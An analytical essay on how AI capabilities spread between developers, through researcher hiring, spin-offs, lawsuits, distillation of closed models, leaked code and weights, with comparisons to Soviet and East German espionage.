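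AI hiring became much more concentrated, though in 2022 it was still less concentrated than other hiring. Companies that have already hired more AI workers also seem to attract more new ones. In the American data, a company that had hired 100 times as many AI workers as another could expect to hire about 124 times as many new ones. For other staff, the same lead would predict about 85 times as many. Li and colleagues note that this could reflect lasting differences between companies, such as better pay, rather than a benefit from earlier hires.

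A growing share of hires went to a small group of companies, but the companies in that group changed more often in AI than elsewhere. Some of that turnover may be chance, because there are so few AI workers that a handful of hires could move a company into or out of the top tenth.

Neither study can show how fast know-how moves between frontier developers. Both identify AI staff by keywords, so a bank's fraud analyst may count the same as someone who designs training runs for the largest models. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout, so the productivity study could include them as sources of staff but not as companies whose sales might benefit. The network data stop in 2022, before the boom that followed ChatGPT, and leave out moves between regions, so they would miss a researcher who left Google for Mistral in Paris. Higher sales are also a poor measure of technical catch-up, since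 a retailer can gain from better forecasts without getting closer to training a frontier model.

### xAI v. OpenAI

In a lawsuit against OpenAI, xAI alleged that eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. It accused one of them, Xuechen Li, of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying code and internal documents to his own device. xAI sued Li separately, and he denied wrongdoing. Copying files like this can also be a crime.

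xAI filed its case against OpenAI on 24 September 2025, as Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025) records. It claimed that OpenAI had organised the departures, or at least benefited from them, to get hold of its secrets. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case the following week.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's amended complaint on 24 February 2026 but let the company try again. xAI alleged that several of the employees had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had downloaded xAI material while negotiating their new jobs. It did not allege that OpenAI had received any of the material or made an offer conditional on getting it. Lin wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who left at about the same time, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)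 reported.

xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, saying that it should have looked into the facts before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The third version of the complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, and wanted to learn what Li knew about it.

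Lin dismissed this version with prejudice on 15 June 2026, so xAI can't file the same claims again. She said that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If such questions were enough to suggest that a company was seeking secrets, any employer could face a lawsuit for holding an interview. According to *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (The Straits Times, 2026), xAI had also failed to show that Li disclosed any secrets in the presentation.

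California law made the case hard to win. According to a Mondaq article about the February ruling, the state's courts reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine because it would in effect restore non-competes, and they hold that merely possessing a secret isn't misuse. xAI therefore needed facts about what OpenAI itself had acquired or used, beyond the fact that people who knew xAI's methods now did similar work for a competitor.

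xAI's early success against Li made this harder. It had obtained an order keeping him out of any role at OpenAI until it confirmed that he no longer had its files, and OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. Since Li never started work, xAI had little basis for claiming that OpenAI had used what he took.

Even a stronger complaint would have been hard to prove. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the lawyer Sarah Tishler describes how courts have inferred copying from externally visible evidence. In a 2019 case, the self-driving car company WeRide accused a former executive of taking its code to a new rival. The rival demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after he left, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed that independently in so little time. The rival had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. The judge found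 this evidence sufficient for a preliminary order against the rival.

Speed is much weaker evidence of theft between frontier developers. OpenAI passed Google's Gemini 3 Pro 23 days after its release, but theft isn't needed to explain that, because both companies were already working on the next model. A frontier developer accused of theft can also point to thousands of its own experiments. If the stolen knowledge is that a method fails, the thief's product will contain no trace of it.

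Tishler adds that developers don't fully understand how their own models work, so a plaintiff may be unable to trace a stolen file's influence on a model. This seems less important than she suggests, because a court doesn't need to understand how a model works to find xAI's code in OpenAI's files or a stolen recipe in its training records. The practical obstacle is that a plaintiff gets to see those records only if its complaint survives long enough, and xAI's didn't.

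The ruling leaves open whether OpenAI learned anything from xAI. The court never examined OpenAI's systems, and California law allowed the people who moved to use anything that counted as general skill. The general skill of engineers who had just helped build a frontier model could be very valuable.

### Non-competes in Britain

British law is more favourable to employers, though it wasn't at first. In the earliest recorded non-compete case, in 1414, an English cloth dyer tried to stop a former worker from practising in the same town for six months, and the judge threatened the employer with jail. Courts now enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest.

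Britain's rules on non-competes matter for AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that the company held some of its British researchers to six-month non-competes and some senior staff to year-long ones, and paid them while they waited. Google said its contracts were in line with market standards. The British government published options for reform in November 2025, including a limit on the length of non-competes and an outright ban.

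A six-month non-compete lasts longer than any model has held the top place since GPT-4, so much of what a researcher knows about a particular model will be out of date by the time they join a rival. The non-compete does less to protect general skill, though the researcher may get rusty, or methods that stay useful through several generations of models. It also delays only the person who leaves. If a colleague in California knows the same secret, a rival can hire that colleague straight away.

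How long a secret lasts therefore depends a good deal on how many people know it. Suppose that 10 percent of a developer's researchers leave each year and half of those who leave join rival frontier developers. If 20 people know a secret, one of them will join a rival each year on average. If only five know it, the average is one every four years. Developers can slow leaks by telling fewer people about each discovery, but then fewer of their own researchers can build on it.

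### The bidding for researchers

Companies can also keep staff by paying them more, or get know-how by outbidding a rival. Wang and colleagues note that in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some leading AI researchers between $200 million and $500 million. That June it also paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work.

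Such sums can make sense for a company with enough chips. If a developer spends $20 billion a year on computing, a researcher who finds a way to get 1 percent more out of it saves the company the equivalent of $200 million a year. The same improvement would be worth $200,000 a year to a start-up that spends $20 million. The largest developers can therefore outbid everyone else for the same skill even if they are no better at using it. They also gain if the researcher brings the improvement from a previous job.

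A company needs more than money to turn hired researchers into a leading laboratory. A team hired from several companies has to learn to work together on unfamiliar software. Meta laid off about 600 people from its AI division in October 2025, only months after making its largest offers. It released Muse Spark in April 2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still alternate in the top places. The layoffs also put several hundred people with experience at Meta back on the job market, and smaller companies could hire some of them.

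### New companies founded by departing staff

Anthropic is the most important case of people leaving a frontier developer to start another. Its founders left OpenAI and set up the company in 2021. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several other founders had worked on GPT-3. California bans non-compete agreements, so OpenAI could not have used one to stop them. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which had long been the leading model.

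The economist Steven Klepper studied rivals founded by former employees, which he called spin-offs, in industries including cars and lasers. In the early American car industry, the most successful companies produced the most spin-offs, and the spin-offs of successful companies tended to outperform other new firms. Klepper thought that founders had learned how to run a car company by working at a good one. They often left after their employer refused to pursue a strategy they thought was right.

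Anthropic fits this pattern quite well. Its founders left OpenAI, a leading company, partly because they disagreed with it about how to develop AI safely. Besides their knowledge of methods, they brought the experience of having trained a large model together, so they could divide up the work of training another without first having to learn how. A rival hiring the same people one at a time would struggle to get this advantage.

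Spin-offs add competitors, but they don't guarantee that an industry will stay competitive. About 500 firms entered the American car industry before 1915, many of them around Detroit, where state law banned non-competes. Within a few decades, three companies sold most of the country's cars. Mass production had lowered the cost per car so much that small companies couldn't keep up, however much their founders knew. Anthropic, a spin-off from OpenAI, kept up partly by raising billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, and came to depend on them.

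Most other spin-offs have not caught up with the leading developers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Within a year, Thinking Machines had lost one co-founder to Meta and two more to OpenAI, who took their know-how back to companies that were already large.

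Whether hiring by rich companies spreads knowledge therefore depends mainly on where the new staff come from. When Meta hires from OpenAI, it learns from a company that is ahead of it and narrows OpenAI's technical lead, while OpenAI keeps almost all of its knowledge. When a large developer hires the founders of a start-up, it may learn something too, but the start-up can lose most of its ability to compete. In July 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of AI programming tools, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Google didn't buy the company, and another start-up, Cognition, soon bought what was left.

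The market for researchers can therefore keep the leading developers close together while making it harder for other companies to join them. Researchers who move among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta shorten those companies' leads over one another, but a company that can't match what these companies pay learns little from the moves. It can still hire people who want something other than the highest salary, such as a larger share of the company or more say over its direction. Anthropic's founders wanted control over their company's direction, which OpenAI could not easily have offered them.

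## Copying a model by training on its outputs

A company that can't match the leading developers' salaries can still buy access to their models and learn from the answers through distillation.

### How distillation works

Suppose a developer has a model that is poor at fixing faulty programs and wants to improve it by distillation. The developer collects many faulty programs, sends them to a better model, the teacher, and saves the replies. It then discards the bad replies, in this case by running each repaired program to check that it works. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining replies piece by piece. This adjusts the student's weights so that it writes something similar when given a similar fault. Developers call this last step supervised fine-tuning.

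A company that sells access to a model can't completely prevent others from copying it, because any answer that is useful to a customer can usually also serve as a worked example for training another model. The company can make copying harder by hiding how the model reached an answer, refusing some customers or limiting how much each one buys.

A model's answers can reveal some of its training data as well as its abilities, because models sometimes memorise parts of that data and repeat them. As *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out, a student model trained on those answers may therefore pick up some of the data that the teacher's developer paid to collect.

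In the original, technical form of distillation, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* traces to a 2015 paper, the student model learns the probability that the teacher model gives to every possible next word. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might give "Canberra" 90 percent and "Sydney" 8 percent, and the student would learn from both numbers. Customers of a closed model generally see only the word it picks, so a student trained on its answers learns less from each one and needs more of them. Alpaca, an early example from 2023, used 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). By 2025, the open dataset OpenThoughts 3 had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens.

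### Permitted and forbidden copying

Frontier developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A company can also learn lawfully from another company's open model. Thinking Machines, for example, used material from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

*Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that most leading sellers of closed models forbid copying a model by training on its outputs in their terms of service. A customer who ignores the ban breaks a contract, which isn't the same as stealing property. Some of the experts quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) point out that a model's output has no copyright.

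Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses "illicit distillation" to mean covert, unauthorised copying on an industrial scale, typically through fake accounts opened with stolen payment cards or login details, so not every breach of terms counts. Such fraud would be wrong whatever the legal status of the model's answers.

### How much the student learns

In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on outputs from three commercial models. They tested it on school word problems (GSM8K) and much harder competition problems (MATH).

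| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The teacher's reasoning accounted for nearly all of the student's gain on the school problems, but on the competition problems it added only 1 to 5 percentage points over training on questions and answers alone. The jump on GSM8K probably exaggerates how much mathematics the student learned, because a starting score below 1 percent suggests that it couldn't yet format its answers as the test required. Llama-3.2-3B is also tiny by current standards, so a frontier-sized student might gain much more or much less.

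Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, thinks distillation helps most with skills that the student model's developer doesn't yet know how to teach. His example in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A set of good answers from one of those models could get a newcomer started. The newcomer would still have to generate and filter many more examples, then train its model with a lot of reinforcement learning.

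Reinforcement learning is harder to copy because the student has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power at this stage, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He also says that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that some teachers' answers unexpectedly make a student worse.

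Anthropic thinks the effect is larger. It says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer examples than Chinese developers have collected. It also found that general reasoning learned this way can help a student model with biology or hacking even when the examples barely mention those subjects. If so, a developer can't keep a dangerous ability from being copied just by blocking questions about it.

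A student model may overtake its teacher. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, assume that it can't, because copying answers creates no information that the teacher lacked. But a developer can check the teacher's answers and train the student only on the correct ones. If a teacher solves a problem half the time, and its attempts are independent, at least one of four attempts will be right 94 percent of the time. A student trained on those correct solutions may learn to solve such problems more reliably than its teacher. It can also learn from several teachers and then improve through its own practice.

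Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of that to distillation from Opus. He is guessing from outside the company, though, and a rival would not have Anthropic's full access to Opus.

### Anthropic's allegations

Anthropic claimed in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were programming, using software tools and long tasks that a model carries out on its own. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so any such use would also have broken its regional restrictions.

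In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports. Anthropic's September report gave much higher figures.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
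| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic also alleges that another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought other people's saved conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax secretly ran a service reselling American models to collect such conversations. It further alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Anthropic says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If that is true, some customers who thought they were judging Moonshot's Kimi were judging Claude, and Kimi would have looked closer to the frontier than it was.

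Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because the evidence is in Anthropic's account records. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping cheaper competitors and a political one, since it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. The number of exchanges also isn't the number of training examples. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude as an assistant in its research, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

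### Replies and doubts

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond to a request for comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis".

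Alibaba didn't respond when Global Times, a Chinese state-linked newspaper, asked it to comment for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and that Chinese companies had advanced lawfully. The article also mentioned that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training on their books without permission. That settlement may make Anthropic's complaint look hypocritical, but it has no bearing on whether anyone copied Claude.

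Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave a more specific reply in July, after American officials accused the company of covertly distilling models including Claude Fable 5. He wrote that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The gap may have been longer, since at least one ranking already included Fable 5 in June. Still, Lambert also thinks Fable 5 came too late to have helped Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report suggests the same, because the Moonshot requests it describes went mostly to Opus models, though Kimi K3 could have learned from those models instead.

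Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to 20 billion tokens, so he accepted that this much material could meaningfully improve a model. But he doubted it was crucial, because working out how to use another model's answers is itself a research problem.

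By September the alleged volumes were much larger. DeepSeek's alleged 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about 80 times the number Lambert had dismissed. But they came too late to explain the quality of DeepSeek V4-Pro, because AISI published its tests of that model the same month. Zhipu had little or no time to use its exchanges to improve GLM-5.2, which came out in June.

Earlier undetected copying, or copying from other American developers, may have helped these models. Distillation probably sped up some Chinese models' progress in programming and tool use, but nobody has shown how many months it saved.

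### Making answers harder to learn from

Developers have tried to make their models' answers less useful for training other models. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start, and Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, which Lambert thinks was probably out of fear of distillation. Claude now summarises its reasoning. Summaries give only partial protection. In *The Distillation Game*, the student model still improved when trained on summaries, though less than when trained on full reasoning.

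A developer can also rewrite its model's reasoning to make it less useful for training other models. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested this on two fairly capable student models, with about 4 and 8 billion weights, and both did worse after training on the altered text. Telling the teacher model to write unhelpful reasoning from the start had almost no effect.

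Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use, bans accounts and sometimes asks customers to prove their identity. American developers also share information about suspected distillation.

In April 2026 the White House science office issued a memorandum on adversarial distillation, its term for this kind of unauthorised copying. The largest campaign Anthropic has measured ran from May to July, so if its figures are right, the memorandum didn't stop the practice. By late July the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was publicly accusing Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology". Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop the practice.

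Sen and colleagues find that a large enough penalty would deter distillation completely if sellers could detect it reliably. But the penalty would be difficult to collect from a copier whose business is mainly in China. Their model also has just one leader and one copier, so deterring the copier leaves customers paying monopoly prices.

### How long the leader earns a premium

A leading AI developer can charge extra while no other model is as good as its own. How long this lasts depends partly on how quickly others can copy the model.

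Collecting the answers takes much less time and money than choosing good questions, filtering the answers and training the student further. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Alibaba's campaign supposedly peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, a copier could match the number of prompts in OpenThoughts 3 in less than half a day. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, even 400 billion tokens would cost only $4 million.

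Suppose the leader spends $1 billion developing a new ability and earns an extra $300 million a month while nobody else offers it. It breaks even after 3.3 months. If a copy arrives after five months, the leader has made a profit of $500 million, but if one arrives after two months, it is still $400 million short. These figures are the same whether the copier spent $50 million or $500 million, but the cost of copying determines how many companies can afford to do it.

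The premium usually shrinks rather than disappearing, because the copy is worse. In Sen and colleagues' model, customers differ in how much they care about quality, and each one buys the model with the highest value of

s × quality − price

where s is that customer's sensitivity to quality. Customers buy nothing if the result would be negative for every model. Suppose s is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the leader's quality is 100, and running the models costs nothing. With no rival, the leader does best by charging 50, and half of all potential customers buy.

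A copier now releases a model with a quality of 60. If the leader keeps its price at 50, the copier earns the most by charging 15, and the leader sells to only one in eight potential customers. If both companies can keep adjusting their prices, the leader ends up charging about 24 and selling to 59 percent of potential customers, but its revenue is 45 percent lower than before the copy arrived. Customers benefit, because about 88 percent of potential customers now buy one of the two models, and those who stay with the leader pay less than half as much.

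The leader's price also affects how much a rival copies. Sen and colleagues find that when the price is low, raising it leads the copier to collect more answers. Above a certain price, the copier collects fewer because it can win customers with a weaker, cheaper model. A leader can respond by distilling its own model and selling the cheaper version, which may make copying unprofitable. Frontier developers already sell small versions of their models, so they may be getting some of this protection unintentionally.

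Releasing new models quickly also protects the premium. If copying takes five months and the leader releases a better model every three, the leader always has a model for sale that nobody has copied. Since newer models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, a copy that takes six months competes mainly with models that customers are already leaving. But the leader has to pay for each new advance, and if it stopped improving its models, it could lose most of its premium within months.

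Another frontier developer often overtakes the leader before a copy can catch up, so copying usually isn't what ends the leader's exclusive position. Distillation does more to limit what the leading developers can charge as a group, because it helps other companies sell models that are nearly as good. American officials have put the cost to Silicon Valley developers at billions of dollars, Music Business Worldwide reports, citing Bloomberg. Customers gain part of that money through lower prices.

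### Withholding the best models

A rival can distil a model only if it can query it. In September, Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which was open to the general public. It said Zhipu had tried to distil hacking skills from Fable, which anyone outside the restricted countries could use, but had given up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model.

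If one developer withholds its best model, copiers may just train on the next best one on sale. Preventing this would require every developer near the frontier to withhold its best models, and each would be tempted to sell them anyway to win the others' customers. Copiers may also gain some of a withheld model's abilities indirectly, by training on the outputs of products, because frontier developers use internal models to generate training material for the models they sell.

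Withholding a new model is expensive, too. Suppose a developer earns $600 million a month from its current model and would earn $1 billion from a new one. Holding the new model back for three months costs $1.2 billion if all its customers stay. If a quarter of them leave for a rival's new release during that time, the developer loses another $450 million. The delay makes copies arrive three months later, but that is worth little if the developer would have replaced the model by then. Lambert expects no leading developer to stop selling direct access to its models soon.

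If developers cut off access to their models, China might be left with fewer serious AI developers, though the richest would still be competing. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the damage would be temporary and would fall mainly on independent companies, because large technology groups such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of data from their own products.

A developer that doesn't sell access to its best model could still use it for its own research, or to find weaknesses in other people's software, without giving outsiders any answers to train on. Distillation is therefore a much weaker check on a small group that keeps a powerful model to itself than on a company that needs paying customers.

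## Stolen and accidentally leaked weights, code and designs

Distillation works only on models that a developer lets outsiders query. Theft or an accidental leak can also expose what the developer keeps private, such as unreleased models, training code and research plans.

### What a thief gains

Stolen weights give a thief the model's current abilities as soon as the thief has chips to run it. The value of the theft depends on how far behind the thief was. A rival developer four months behind gains four months' use of a better model, since it would have reached the same level by itself in that time. A criminal group that could never train such a model keeps the advantage until an equally good one is free to download. At the recent pace of open models, that takes about half a year, or longer for difficult work such as hacking.

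Weights also help a rival a little with its next model. The rival can train them further and can distil them without setting up fake accounts, using the full word probabilities that customers never see. But it still doesn't know how the leader made them.

Training code shows how the leading developer trains its models, including details that papers leave out. Cottier's guesses about GPT-3 suggest that having the code saves newcomers months and experienced developers weeks. Research plans and results show what the leader intends to try next and what has already failed. A rival can then start on the same ideas early and avoid repeating failures, though this information is of little use to anyone who can't run the experiments.

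| What leaks | Main benefit | Who gains most | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the best model | Its current abilities | Groups far behind the frontier | Until an equally good model is available |
| Training code | Less engineering work | Developers that can train large models | Possibly several generations of models |
| Research plans and results | An earlier start and fewer dead ends | Close rivals | Until rivals would have found the same things |

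The effect of a single theft of ideas also fades. In the simple lead model, if secrets last 12 months on average and a rival steals them all from the leader, the lead drops to zero, but the leader rebuilds half of it in about eight months. A spy who stays in place has a more lasting effect. If spying doubles the leak rate, a lead of 3.6 months shrinks to 1.8 months and stays there.

### What the known AI leaks changed

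Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone put them online for anyone to download. Hobbyists soon had small versions running on laptops, and university groups turned the weights into chatbots. But LLaMA was only somewhat better than GPT-3, and OpenAI, which released GPT-4 in mid-March, stayed in front for almost a year. Meta's licence also ruled out commercial use, so companies couldn't openly sell products built on the leaked copy. In July, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most businesses to use it. The leak gave many more people a model to experiment with but did not visibly shorten OpenAI's lead.

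In March 2026 Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool, by mistakenly including it in a routine update. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the leak covered around 500,000 lines of code but no model weights. The code was for the harness, the software around a model that provides instructions for using other tools and limits what the model does. Anthropic blamed human error and said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data.

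Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations taken down from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. The takedowns came too late to contain the ideas. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* recounts that a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had already used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language. Copyright doesn't cover ideas, so a rewrite can be much harder to remove than a copy, and AI tools now make rewriting quick.

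Competitors learned from the leak about features that Anthropic hadn't released, which Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) called a detailed roadmap. They also learned that one of Anthropic's defences against distillation is to slip fake descriptions of software tools into the material that a copier collects. Copiers who know this can try to filter the descriptions out. Live in the Future quotes Paul Price, a security specialist, who called the leak "more embarrassing than detrimental", but the article also argues that the code gave start-ups a blueprint for solving hard problems in designing this kind of software.

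Later events fit Price's view better. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) described the leak as a strategic loss for a company with annualised revenue of $19 billion. Five months later, Anthropic was still receiving nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel. An earlier version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025, and the tool became popular anyway. Perhaps Anthropic would have grown faster without the leaks, but customers were paying largely for the model, which rivals couldn't get from the code.

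Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole information by copying thousands of pages about the hardware and software that the company uses to train large models. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. In a November 2023 document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan claimed that it only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's system.

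In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported. In September he sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison for the trade-secret thefts.

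Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is contesting his conviction. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, as well as the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan.

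The theft seems not to have increased competition. Zhisuan developed some software for training models, but Ding's lawyers say the company is now defunct. The lawyers had a reason to play down the harm, but nobody has identified a competitor that used the files to catch up with Google.

These cases are a biased sample because outsiders hear about public leaks and thieves who get caught, but would not hear about a competent spy. Cold War spying is better evidence in this respect, because historians have since been able to read the spies' own files.

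### Soviet nuclear espionage

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after the United States. It was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose design the Soviets had received from two separate spies. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports the historian David Holloway's estimate that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. If so, spies cut the American monopoly from six or seven years to about four.

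Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything the spies sent, partly because it could have been an American trick and the scientists had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. Gordin accepts that spying removed a lot of uncertainty. The essay replies that checking a design should be easier than inventing one, which seems right, but Holloway's estimate of two to three years is still an expert's guess.

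Most of the work in the Manhattan Project went into producing material for the bombs, and the Soviets had to do that work too. They had the design for a plutonium bomb in 1945, but their first reactor for making plutonium didn't start up until 1948. They also needed uranium ore, and the Western Allies had bought up most of the world's best supplies. The stolen design made this control over ore less effective, because poor ore was good enough for making plutonium. The simplest type of bomb used uranium instead, and separating enough of the right kind from poor ore would have been slow and expensive.

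Holloway adds that the Soviets could use what they stole because their own physicists were already advanced. Less capable countries would have gained far less from the same documents. The Soviets also got help from the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that the American government published days after bombing Hiroshima. It showed which methods were worth trying.

### East German industrial espionage

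*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) gives the best measurement of what industrial spying achieves. East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept a record of what its informants in the West sent home. Glitz and Meyersson matched all the information recorded from 1970 to 1989 to industrial sectors, then tested whether East Germany caught up faster in sectors where it had received more. They measured progress by total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

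East Germany's spying narrowed its productivity gap with West Germany. By one estimate, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without it. For example, an East German industry that was half as productive as its West German counterpart would have been only 43 percent as productive without the stolen information. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), a summary from a Washington think tank, adds that a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points.

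Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. A company might get much of the benefit of secrecy by guarding a few discoveries, if it could tell in advance which ones mattered. The gains were also larger in sectors closer to the West German frontier. That fits the idea of absorptive capacity and suggests that stolen AI methods would help the leader's nearest rivals most.

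Glitz and Meyersson also found signs that spying crowded out East Germany's own research. This can do harm in the long run, because a country that does less research may lose the expertise it needs to use what it steals. East Germany never caught up with West Germany, despite sharing its language and stealing from it for two decades. But East Germany had a badly run planned economy and limited access to Western equipment, so a well-funded AI company might make much better use of stolen information.

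### Copying fighter aircraft

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that latecomers no longer have an "advantage of backwardness" in advanced weapons, which have become too complex to copy easily. Scholars of international relations used to assume that latecomers had this advantage because they could copy what the leaders paid to invent. Britain launched a new era of battleships with HMS Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service three years later. China began flying its J-20 stealth fighter operationally in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22 entered service, despite extensive spying on American aircraft programmes.

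Complex machines are hard to copy because so many parts have to work together. If an aircraft depends on 1,000 parts and each has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, the chance that they all work is only 37 percent. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) points out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with a single engine. Engines were one of China's main weaknesses, and a drawing of an engine doesn't show how to make it that reliable.

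China has since built large numbers of J-20s and fitted them with Chinese engines, so the obstacles delayed it for a long time but didn't stop it. A copy also doesn't have to be as good as the original to matter in a war.

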